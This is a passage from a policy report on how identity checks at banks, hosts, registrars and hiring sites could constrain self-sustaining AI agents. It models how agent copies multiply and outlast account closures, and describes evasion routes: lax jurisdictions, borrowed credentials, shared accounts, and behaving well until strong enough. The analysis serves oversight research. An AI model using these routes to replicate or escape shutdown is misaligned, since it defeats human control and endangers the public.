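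Better detection of fakes can strengthen remote checks, and so can checking a passport's chip instead of a picture of the passport. The chip in a modern passport contains the holder's details and photograph, digitally signed by the issuing government. A bank can have the customer read the chip with a phone and then check the signature. An AI model that can draw a flawless passport page still can't produce the signature without the government's secret key. Many chips also contain their own secret key, which they use to respond to a random challenge, so a copy of the data fails too.

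A chip doesn't prove that the person holding the passport is its owner, so the bank still has to match the person's face to a photograph. But a government has now approved that photograph, which removes the forger's main advantage.

In-person checks test whether somebody is physically present. NIST sets three levels of identity assurance. Level 1, which applicants can pass remotely, is meant to limit automated mass sign-ups and catch invented people. Level 2 can also be passed remotely but requires more evidence that the applicant owns the identity. Organisations that check people remotely at this level must also screen the images for signs of AI generation, according to iProov (2025). Level 3 requires the applicant to visit a site, meet a trained member of staff and give a biometric such as a fingerprint. An agent can't do that, and anyone it hired as a stand-in would have to appear in front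 of a witness.

The guidelines took almost four years and drew nearly 6,000 public comments (NIST, 2025). They bind only federal agencies, and private firms follow them by choice. One weakness is that a document from a bank or mobile phone company can count as "fair" evidence of identity, so someone with a false account at a careless bank could use it to help pass a check elsewhere. Jakimenko (2026) argues in *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks* that the EU's AI Act should include rules on identity verification but doesn't.

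A digital identity wallet works much like the passport chip. The government checks a person once and puts a signed credential on their phone, and the phone proves that it holds the credential when a bank asks. The US Treasury's *Report to Congress from the Secretary of the Treasury on Innovative Technologies* (2026) observes that the cryptography often stops criminals from recreating an identity, even with AI. Thieves can target the phone instead. The *2026 ITRC Trends in Identity Report* (2026), from the Identity Theft Resource Center, a non-profit that helps victims, found that people who suffered several identity crimes most often reported a hijacked account together with unauthorised access to a device. It counts 178 people with exactly this pair.

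Few of these defences are compulsory when someone opens an account. Most countries issue passports with chips, but the US identification rule doesn't require banks to read the chip or customers to visit a branch. EU member states must offer their citizens a digital identity wallet by late 2026, and banks must accept it by late 2027. Some American states issue driving licences for phones, and NIST is piloting their use with financial institutions. Many American banks are holding back because they want clearer guidance on whether a digital credential satisfies the rules, and because they worry about criticism from examiners and the cost of replacing old computer systems. The Treasury says credentials that customers can use at more than one institution are "still not widespread".

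An agent in late 2026 would therefore mostly face the weaker checks. It could still get an account under the stronger ones, but it would need a real person or that person's phone.

### What stronger checks cost honest people

Every check also turns away people who should pass. In the Homeland Security test, six of the seven document systems missed the target for accepting genuine documents. People without papers fail before any software is involved. NIST asks organisations to train *trusted referees*, who can decide a case when someone lacks the usual documents or has recently changed their name. It also lets somebody who knows the applicant vouch for them, for example if the applicant is homeless. Banks pay for the staff time this takes, but a low-margin web host probably wouldn't. A convincing fake could also deceive a referee who works by video.

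Privacy critics object even to checks that work perfectly, because a rule meant to keep agents out also applies to humans, and people with ordinary reasons to stay anonymous no longer can. When the Treasury asked for comments on digital identity, members of the public opposed identification requirements in decentralised finance, partly for this reason.

The documents collected for identity checks also become a target for thieves. Commenters warned the Treasury that some digital identity systems could build up large stores of personal data, and the Treasury cites recent breaches at financial firms as an example of the danger. Thieves can use genuine names, birth dates and passport scans to pass validation elsewhere, so a badly designed identity check can help impostors get through other checks. Some in the industry reply that banks already keep copies of paper documents and that these may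 be the greater risk.

A credential can prove a fact without revealing a name by using a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true while disclosing nothing else. A hosting company could ask whether a customer is an adult whose identity some bank has checked, and the customer's phone would prove that the answer is yes. The company would then hold no passport scan that could be stolen. This would keep out an agent with no human behind it as effectively as asking for a name. The issuer can also revoke a credential. A government that issues identity wallets usually registers deaths too, so it could cancel a dead operator's credential long before a hosting company learned of the death.

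Attribution is harder to reconcile with privacy. If an agent defrauds someone while using a borrowed credential, the victim has no name to give the police, so lending a credential is safer for the lender than lending a bank account. Some commenters told the Treasury that digital credentials could leave an audit trail that lets the authorities link a person to a crime. That would restore the lender's fear of getting caught, but somebody would have to keep a record connecting each proof to a name, which the privacy critics wanted to avoid.

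## Countries with weak rules

If firms in one country reject an agent, it can apply to firms in another a minute later, because it doesn't have to travel. How much one country with weak rules undermines identity checks elsewhere depends on whether an agent can find a seller there that doesn't check identity, and whether what it buys there is useful in other countries.

### Shopping for a company

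The best evidence on how easily a customer can find such a seller comes from the trade in *shell companies*, which exist only on paper. A shell company would suit an agent because it is a legal person. Incorporation firms charge between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars to set one up. International standards require that the authorities be able to find the human who owns it, but in practice that depends on whether the incorporation firm asked for proof of identity.

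About a decade before they wrote to 5,000 banks, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested incorporation firms. In *Global Shell Games*, they describe sending 7,466 emails from 21 invented consultants to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each email asked for a confidential company and its price, and nearly all asked what documents the firm would need, but the researchers never bought a company. Some consultants came from low-risk countries such as Norway, and others from countries with a reputation for corruption or terrorism. Some emails mentioned the rules or offered extra money for breaking them.

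Of the firms that replied, 22 percent asked for no identity document. Another 26 percent asked for something weaker than a certified copy of a passport or similar document, so 48 percent fell short of the standard. About a quarter asked for the certified copy, and the rest refused the business.

The researchers also calculated that a customer would have to approach an average of 25.2 firms in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 7.8 in rich ones to get an offer with no documents required. American incorporation firms were laxer than those of any country except Kenya. Good Authority's *For research we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* describes a radio journalist who set up one company in Belize and another in Delaware in 2012. Only the Belize incorporation firm followed the identity rule.

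Tax havens were therefore about three times stricter than rich countries, but an agent can send 25 emails as easily as eight. In several countries that regulate incorporation firms, the firms almost always followed the rule, and in eight countries no firm offered an untraceable company. So the rule works where it is enforced, but an agent refused there could write to firms elsewhere.

Threats worked only when they came from an enforcer the firms knew. In the United States, 11.1 percent of emails produced an offer that required no documents, and mentioning the tax authority cut that share to 7.6 percent. Mentioning penalties from the FATF did not significantly change how firms abroad responded.

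As with the banks, these were only offers by email. An agent with a shell company would still have to get past a bank's questions about the company's owners to open an account, though the company's name might satisfy a web host or a registrar.

### Ownership rules since then

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a second round of just over 5,400 emails, sent in 2020 and 2021. The share of emails that drew an offer with no documents required rose from 8.7 to 10 percent, and the share that drew a request for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. The list of firms changed between rounds, so compliance may not have worsened, but there was no sign of improvement after a decade of reform.

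The main reform of that decade was the public register of beneficial owners, which Britain and the European Union promoted. When the 2022 paper appeared, these registers did not verify what owners declared, and Britain's listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

The United States chose a register of company owners that only the authorities could consult, then mostly abandoned it. The Corporate Transparency Act required companies to report their owners to FinCEN, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted domestic companies. According to the US Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and will delete the information Americans had already reported. Foreign companies registered in the United States must still name their foreign owners. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the change would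 spare millions of law-abiding businesses a burden without compromising national security.

The register never stopped anyone from forming a company, but losing it makes owners harder to trace. An investigator who traces an agent to a Delaware company now depends on the company's bank or incorporation firm having recorded the owner. The United States, whose incorporation firms did almost worst in the experiment, has therefore given up its main alternative source of ownership information. The register may not have been very reliable, since someone who hides behind a company can also lie on a form.

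### Crypto firms

The FATF has rated 149 countries on their rules for exchanges and other cryptocurrency firms. By April 2026 it had found one fully compliant, 51 largely compliant, 64 partially compliant and 33 not compliant. The ratings on the individual requirements, from the FATF's July 2026 review, are more useful here:

| What the country must do | Countries that meet or mostly meet it | Share |
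|---|---|---|
| Make crypto firms get a licence or register | 59 | 40% |
| Find firms that operate without one | 62 | 42% |
| Supervise firms' compliance | 62 | 42% |
| Make firms take preventive measures, such as identifying customers and passing on names with transfers | 43 | 29% |

Even 43 is probably too high a count of countries that enforce identity rules, because the ratings mostly assess law on paper. Findley, Gullo and colleagues compared the strictness of countries' financial laws in 2010 with how their incorporation firms behaved. The two were correlated, but the laws accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation in the firms' behavior. In the FATF's survey, 91 countries said they had passed the Travel Rule on customers' names, but 55 of them had not yet issued a finding or taken any action against a firm under it. The other 36 said they had, but nobody has verified their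 answers.

An agent needs only one country with weak rules, because a crypto firm can serve customers anywhere. The FATF describes offshore firms that lower their identity requirements to attract customers and undercut stricter rivals on price. These firms still depend on stricter countries, because many use accounts at licensed exchanges or banks to turn tokens into ordinary money. Some get these accounts by posing as retail customers, but the accounts carry far more traffic than a retail customer's would, so a careful bank can notice and close them. More than a third of the countries that license crypto firms also claim authority over some foreign ones, such as those that advertise to their residents.

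### Hosts that ignore complaints

Some web hosts specialise in customers whom other hosts would expel, a trade called *bulletproof hosting*. The Russian-speaking host Virtualine kept serving a distributor of child sexual abuse material after police in Germany, Canada and Australia sent it notices, according to *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026). A host like this won't check whether a customer is an AI agent whose operator has died.

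Governments moved against several such hosts in 2025 and 2026, with mixed results. The European Union sanctioned Stark Industries, a British-registered firm with Moldovan owners, in May 2025. News of the sanctions had leaked twelve days earlier, and *One Step Ahead* (2025), by the security firm Recorded Future, shows that Stark had been moving its Russian network to another company since April. Nine days after the sanctions, Stark reappeared under a new name and a Dutch company. Recorded Future calls the sanctions "largely ineffective". The weak point in this case was inside the EU itself.

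The United States sanctioned Aeza, based in St Petersburg, on 1 July 2025. By 20 July the security firm Silent Push had detected blocks of Aeza's internet addresses moving to a company called Hypercore. The United States did not list Hypercore as a front until November, after it had operated as one for about four months, according to Willkie's *United States joins Australia and the United Kingdom to sanction Media Land* (2025).

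Media Land, the main target of the November sanctions, lasted until the following April, when its operator's service went down for several days and customers left. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) links the collapse to a Moscow court's house-arrest order against the operator in a payment-fraud case. The Russian order therefore seems to have been more effective than the sanctions imposed by three foreign governments. But detaining an operator does not always stop the business. According to The Insider, an investigative news site, another Moscow court ordered the detention of Aeza's chief executive in April 2025, and somebody was still moving the company's network in July.

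In October 2026 the FBI seized Virtualine's web address. TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis firm quoted by Kapko, said the seizure disrupted the host but did not show that it had stopped working. The firm added that Virtualine's payment records survive on the blockchain and show who paid. An agent that rented from Virtualine with cryptocurrency would therefore have linked its wallet to a host whose customers investigators study closely.

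Intel 471 concludes that the crackdown has broken up the market without reducing demand. A host may disappear overnight, which would hurt an agent that keeps everything on one machine but do little harm to one with copies at several hosts. The agent that sells market reports needs only a lawful host that asks for little identification, and such hosts probably far outnumber the bulletproof ones.

Russia's digital ministry wants to cut the ways hosting customers may identify themselves from six to three: the state's online services portal, biometrics, or an in-person visit with a passport. In July 2026 hosting firms asked the ministry to let foreigners keep identifying themselves by a bank payment, according to CNews' *Провайдеры просят власти смягчить правила верификации иностранцев* (2026). They warned that foreign customers would otherwise move to hosts abroad that have looser identity checks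 and pay no Russian tax.

The request shows how competition between countries weakens identity checks even where a government wants them. The requested change would also loosen the rule less than it might seem to, because a customer who identifies himself by bank payment has already passed a bank's check. An agent with only a cryptocurrency wallet would therefore fail under either version of the rule.

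### How large states reach abroad

A government that can't change another country's rules can still pressure firms there. The United States has three strong ways to do this.

The United States' oldest means of pressure abroad is its control over dollars. When banks in two other countries settle a debt in dollars, the payment usually passes through accounts they hold with American banks, a process called *dollar clearing*. The Treasury can order American banks to close such accounts. It used this power in October 2025 against Huione, a Cambodian money-laundering group, and a foreign bank that wants to keep its own dollar accounts has good reason to avoid Huione too.

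Ordinary sanctions freeze assets in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with the target. The US can also use *secondary sanctions*, which threaten foreigners who go on dealing with it. A US threat of secondary sanctions made SWIFT drop Iranian institutions in 2018. Even without such a threat, many foreign banks avoid anyone on the US sanctions list. The US Treasury has listed a serving Cambodian senator, Kok An, as part of a campaign against online scam centres, and it added 35 more targets in a single later action.

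The third is the supply of advanced chips. The few companies that make them depend on American designs and tools, so the US government can require a licence for sales between two foreign countries. The November 2026 rule on remote access extends this to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

All three work when the foreign firm stands to lose more in America than it earns from the customer. A bank with billions in dollar business will drop a dubious client, and a data centre operator will do so to keep receiving chips. Large sums of money and large clusters of chips are therefore hard to obtain even in a country with weak rules.

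A small host that is paid in cryptocurrency has little to lose. An agent that rents a server from it for $20 a month in stablecoins needs no dollar account, and the server runs on ordinary processors that no government rations. The stablecoin's issuer could freeze the agent's wallet, but only if somebody thought it worth the trouble. The FATF's example of a freeze involved more than $29 million. Enforcement against hosts has likewise followed serious harm. Law360's *'Bulletproof Hosting' Providers Indicted For Aiding Hacks* describes an indictment of three Russians, unsealed in July 2026, over attacks that cost victims more than $62 million. Prosecutors probably wouldn't make the same effort over a server hosting a shop that sells market reports.

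### The most exposed service

Of the four services, small-server rental is the most vulnerable to a single country with weak rules. A server in such a country works for customers everywhere, and no second firm has to approve it. If all countries but one made hosts identify every customer, an agent could run from the remaining country almost as well as before. This is less true of an agent that needs hundreds of advanced chips, because the US government can influence their supply.

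A domain name works everywhere, but the operator of its ending can withdraw it. The US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026) reports that the FBI seized virtualine.net. An American company runs .net and .com, so a court in Virginia could order the seizure wherever the owners lived. An agent can avoid this by choosing the ending of a country that ignores American courts, but customers may trust it less.

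Banking is less exposed to weak rules abroad, because banks can refuse transfers from accounts in countries with lax identity checks. Such refusals do not constrain an agent that uses only stablecoins.

Hiring is the least exposed to weak rules abroad when the job must be done in a particular place, such as photographing a shopfront in Leeds or keeping a laptop at an American address. But if a helper only has to lend a passport or an account, an agent can again recruit in the country where the risk of prosecution is lowest.

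## What an imperfect barrier achieves

Agents can get past every check examined so far at least some of the time. Some host will rent a small server without asking for a name, and a person who lends a passport can get an agent a bank account. The three positions differ on whether such checks are still worth having. Denton asks only that they make unwanted activity harder. Qu and colleagues accept that checks would make self-sustaining agents rarer, but think a few could still do serious damage. Advocates of registration also expect some agents to get past the checks, and argue that a register would make those agents easier to turn away. Much of this dispute is about how fast agents can replace the accounts and copies they lose.

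### Two conditions for an agent that lasts

One of two conditions that Qu and colleagues set for an agent to keep running without a sponsor is that its expected revenue at least covers its operating cost. That cost includes queries to an AI model, paid tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and work wasted on failures. An agent that falls short can run on savings for a while. Sigil, the developer of Automaton, a program meant to fund itself, says that an agent "stops existing" if it cannot pay.

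The other condition is that new copies of the agent must appear faster than anyone shuts down the old ones. A profitable agent can fail to meet it, because a host or bank can close its account however much it earns.

The list of operating costs leaves out the price of getting past an identity check. If each new copy needs its own account, that price limits how many copies the agent can afford. Monitoring also matters because it determines how long each account lasts.

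### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose each copy of an agent clears $8 a day after its running costs, a usable account costs $150, and an account lasts 60 days on average before somebody closes it. The copies spend everything they clear on accounts for new copies. Then:

daily growth = (money cleared per copy per day ÷ price of an account) − (1 ÷ account life in days)

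That gives 8/150 − 1/60, or about 3.7 percent a day. The table changes one input at a time.

| Cleared per copy per day | Price of an account | Account life | Daily growth | Doubling time | Time from one copy to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | $150 | 60 days | 3.7% | 19 days | About six months |
| $8 | $400 | 60 days | 0.33% | 208 days | Almost six years |
| $8 | $400 | 40 days | −0.5% | Shrinks | Never |
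| $40 | $400 | 40 days | 7.5% | 9 days | About three months |

Under the formula, the population grows if an account brings in more than its price before it closes. In the first two rows, an account brings in $480 over its life, which is more than either price. In the third, it brings in $320 and costs $400, so the population does not grow.

A 40-day account life with a $150 price would still leave growth of 2.8 percent a day, and a $400 price with a 60-day life would still leave slow growth. Combining the 40-day life with the $400 price turns growth into decline, although neither check is close to perfect. This is the best argument for an imperfect barrier. Even in the second row, where the barrier fails, investigators have almost six years before the agent has a thousand copies.

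The last row is the best argument against relying on an imperfect barrier. The checks are the same, but each account now earns $1,600 before it closes. To stop this population, the checks would have to push the price of an account above $1,600 or close accounts within ten days, and rules that strict would also shut out many honest customers.

High account prices may also favour dishonest agents. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent told to maximise revenue could discover that spam or fraud pays better than lawful work, even if its developer never intended it to do either. At $400 an account, the honest seller of market reports might go out of business while a fraudulent one survived. However, fraud should shorten an account's life, because victims complain and banks look for it.

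### Published figures in place of the invented ones

There are few measurements of what an agent earns when it has to find its own work. The agent in the LinkedIn post cited earlier earned about $200 in a week from blog posts. If it had run continuously on a model costing a dollar an hour, it would have cleared about $32, or $4.60 a day. That is in the same range as the invented $8, though it combines one agent's revenue with another model's running costs.

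The most careful attempt, *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), went much worse. The researchers gave six agents $600 each and let them run until the money was gone, but none earned enough to keep running. From 9 May they instead paid each agent $15 a day, and on day 85 one agent sold a book of its own essays to a stranger for $5. The researchers blame both the agents, which were much worse at finding useful work than at doing work they were assigned, and an internet that gives agents almost no way to earn money.

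Identity checks were part of that obstacle. Agents could not get an identity or a wallet by themselves, so humans had to create their accounts. The experiment used models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and stronger ones now exist, so it is better evidence about mid-2026 than about later agents.

One of the six, samiopenlife, keeps a blog. Its post *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* describes one paid job, building a bot for a client, and none afterwards. The $2,370 is exactly 79 times the agent's stated budget of $30 a day, so it is probably the amount budgeted, not the amount spent. The smaller sums in the researchers' paper would put the total at about half that. On either figure, the agent earned far less than its costs.

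The blog is also the only published evidence this report found of how long an agent's accounts last. A site for programmers banned the agent after about 30 days of regular posting, and a Japanese one suspended it. Neither gave a reason. A third limited how often it could post, and the agent got no work from two marketplaces for agents. All five channels failed within 40 days. These were publishing and job sites, and a bank might take much longer to notice anything.

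Prices are slightly better documented. The RentAHuman advertisements offered $150 to $200 for a verified account. *SoK: The Ghost Trilemma* (2023), a paper on telling real users from fake ones, used estimates of $200 for a false identity document and $25 to $300 for a false credit card. By those estimates, a document and a card together would cost $225 to $500, so both invented prices are plausible.

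With the blogging agent's $4.60 a day and accounts at $150, the population grows by 1.4 percent a day if an account lasts 60 days and shrinks by 0.3 percent a day if it lasts 30. Whether it grows depends on account life, the input with the least evidence behind it.

Earning power is easier to track. The best score on the freelance test that the Center for AI Safety helped develop rose more than sixteenfold in little over a year, while earnings rise fivefold between the last two rows of the table, from $8 to $40. Scores don't convert directly into income, since the better results also cost more to produce, but a fivefold rise in earnings is plausible.

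Low demand might stop growth before the checks do. AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* lists 96,056 services that are sold to software and have measured use. Calls to them over 30 days to early December 2026 were worth $74,931 at list price. AgentMarketIndex is a little-known site, and it multiplies calls by advertised prices instead of measuring actual payments. Still, $74,931 a month would cover the running costs of only about a hundred copies at a dollar an hour. The population in the first row would reach that size in about four months. After that, copies selling to other software would be competing for the same customers, though an agent that sells to humans has a far larger market.

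### Closures that hit many copies at once

The worked example treats closures as independent, but copies of one agent have a lot in common. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), which models AI systems as a population, points out that a fault in shared infrastructure or a coordinated shutdown can hit every member of a lineage at once.

Money is the most likely link between copies. The formula assumes that they pool what they earn and spend it immediately. If each copy saved alone, and lost its savings when its account closed, growth in the first row would fall from 3.7 to 2.0 percent a day, and the population in the second row would shrink. Pooling also creates what Qu and colleagues call a centralised control point. They have in mind a developer withdrawing the money, but a stablecoin issuer freezing the shared wallet would have the same effect.

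Sharing accounts has a similar trade-off. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz et al., 2026) studies attackers who pose as many people, and shows that a check priced per identity costs them much less than its designers intended when one phone number or device can serve several identities. If five copies shared each $400 account in the third row, a copy would need only $80 to start. The shrinking population would instead grow by 7.5 percent a day, the same as if its earnings had risen fivefold, but each account closure would stop five copies.

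Sharing also leaves a trace that a firm can look for. Maleki and colleagues cite a study of Google accounts in which 58 percent of the abusive accounts used a phone number shared by five or more accounts. They compare responses using prices from 2013 and 2014. With SIM cards at the top of the reported price range, a limit of three accounts per number removed the attacker's whole saving and cost a person with one account nothing. Raising the price of a verification code by a cent cost an honest person a cent but didn't affect the attacker, who was using SIM cards instead. So firms would do better to limit sharing than to make every check more expensive. But a limit works only if the firm can link accounts to the same number or person, and privacy critics object to that kind of linking.

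Agents may also share a supplier without planning to. According to BestHub's *Automaton*, a promotional write-up, a service called Conway Cloud sells servers, access to leading AI models and domain names to agents that pay in stablecoins and have no human account. The write-up reports that more than 18,000 agents registered within days of launch. Identity checks almost completely failed to exclude these agents. But Conway presumably buys the models and domain names in its own name, and Sigil reports buying more servers for it. If a court ruled against Conway or a model developer closed its account, thousands of agents that never showed anyone an identity document could be cut off.

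### Silence between firms, patience and fast harm

An account closure at one firm can lead to closures at others only if those firms learn of it. A US bank that suspects a customer reports to the Treasury, but the host renting the same customer a server gets no warning from that report. An agent can therefore lose one account and open the next with a firm that doesn't know about the closure. If a shared warning after each closure led to one additional closure, accounts would last 30 days on average instead of 60, and the population in the second row would shrink by 1.3 percent a day. This would have the same effect as doubling the intensity of monitoring, but a mistaken warning would also cause an honest customer to lose several accounts at once.

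Agents can share warnings more easily. When one of the six agents in the experiment by Masumori and colleagues found that a job marketplace was a scam, it warned the others. The agents also drafted a scheme in which the group would confirm that an agent's host had gone down before an encrypted copy moved elsewhere. Copies of one agent could tell each other which banks close accounts quickly.

An agent might also give nobody a reason to close its account. Monitoring is meant to detect crime and odd behaviour, so an agent that sells sound reports and pays its bills could keep its accounts indefinitely. With no closures, the population in the second and third rows would grow by 2 percent a day and double every 35 days, and only the price of accounts would slow it. Such an agent may never do any harm, but its good conduct gives a bank little evidence of that. An agent that intends harm could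 also behave well until it has enough money, copies or helpers for a closed account to matter much less.

A short-lived account is enough to do some kinds of harm. *Account Verification on Social Media* (2023) describes how, after Twitter changed its verification process in late 2022, an account impersonating the drug company Eli Lilly got a blue check mark and announced that insulin was free. Twitter took about eight hours to remove it. By then Eli Lilly's market value had fallen by billions of dollars in unusually heavy trading, though other causes may have contributed. Eight hours is too short for an agent that has to earn back $150 at $8 a day, but long enough for one that just needs to post one message or make one irreversible payment, so only the check at sign-up helps against this kind of harm.

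Copies may also work better together than alone. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) treats growth as additions minus losses, as the worked example does, but considers agents that add members by breaking into computers. If the agents act separately, the group's size doesn't affect whether it grows. If they cooperate and larger groups are more likely to succeed, there can be a threshold size below which the group shrinks and above which it grows quickly. Crawley and Tanaka present this as a simplified theory and don't know whether any real group is near such a threshold.

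If this result is right, friction helps more than the formula suggests while there are few agents, because it could keep a group under the threshold. It would help less against someone rich enough to launch a large group on the first day. The result also means that a barrier that held against a handful of agents in a trial might not hold against hundreds.

### The four services scored

The scores below are judgements based on the evidence in the earlier sections. They apply to an ordinary agent that needs one small server and a modest income.

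| Service | Exclusion | Attribution | Cut-off | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking and payments | **Strong without a helper.** An account needs a real person or company, though stablecoins avoid the bank | **Medium.** The bank has a name on file, but it may belong to a money mule | **Strong once somebody notices.** Banks can freeze accounts, and issuers can freeze stablecoins | **Medium.** A borrowed account costs money and needs replacing |
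| Compute | **Weak.** One lax host in one country is enough | **Weak.** A small customer may have given only a wallet address | **Medium.** The host can switch off the machine, but copies elsewhere carry on | **Weak.** The agent can quickly rent another server |
| Domain names | **Weak.** An agent with a mailbox can pass the usual check | **Medium in the EU, weak elsewhere.** Registrars must answer lawful requests within 72 hours, but the name may be false | **Medium.** Suspension takes down the site and its email wherever the server is | **Weak.** A new name costs about $10, though regular customers may be lost |
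| Hiring | **Weak.** Sites check workers more than employers | **Medium.** Police can question the worker, who may know little | **Medium.** One arrest can end many jobs, but the agent can recruit again | **Medium.** Long-term helpers want paying for the risk |

Banks score highest on exclusion and cut-off, and no service scores higher on attribution or delay, which supports Denton's choice to start there. Exclusion is weak for every other service, and computing power is the weakest row. The barrier is stronger for an agent that wants hundreds of advanced chips, because sellers of that much capacity now have to ask who owns the customer.

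### Which agents the checks stop

The checks work best against *a weak agent with no helpers*. It can't open a bank account, so it can't take card payments and can sell only to the small market that pays in stablecoins. The six agents in the experiment by Masumori and colleagues are the closest real cases, and they failed even though humans opened accounts for them. Checks by hosts and registrars add little, because Conway Cloud or a similar service will sell to an agent that has stablecoins. Hiring sites don't exclude the agent either, but it can seldom afford a long-term helper.

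*An agent with a hidden principal* passes the checks at account opening because the human behind it can pass them or pay someone else to, so the checks do almost nothing to keep it out. They are useful mainly for the records they create, which may lead back to that human. The bank's records are the most useful, followed by the testimony of a helper who fears prosecution. A principal who wants money leaves a trail when collecting the profits, but one who releases the agent out of malice or conviction need not collect anything. Such a principal can also cover the agent's losses, so it no longer matters whether each account earns back its price. Closing accounts then uses up the principal's money and patience, which takes longer the more they have of each.

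*A highly capable agent* is the hardest to constrain. It can earn enough to make the price of accounts trivial, or break into computers instead of buying accounts. None of the four services could stop it from running, but banks and human helpers could still limit what it does in the physical world, where it needs people, goods and premises.

Stopping an agent that got past these checks would take a deliberate effort to find it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, judged in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents inside AI companies could not yet hide a sizeable unauthorised operation from an active investigation, or keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. It expected more robust operations to become much more plausible within months. AI companies also control their own machines, whereas nobody has that kind of control over agents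 spread across the internet.

The checks mostly delay such an agent, and the delay may be short. A US bank normally has 30 days to report a suspicious customer. In that time, the population in the second row of the worked example would grow by about a tenth, and the one in the last row would grow about ninefold.
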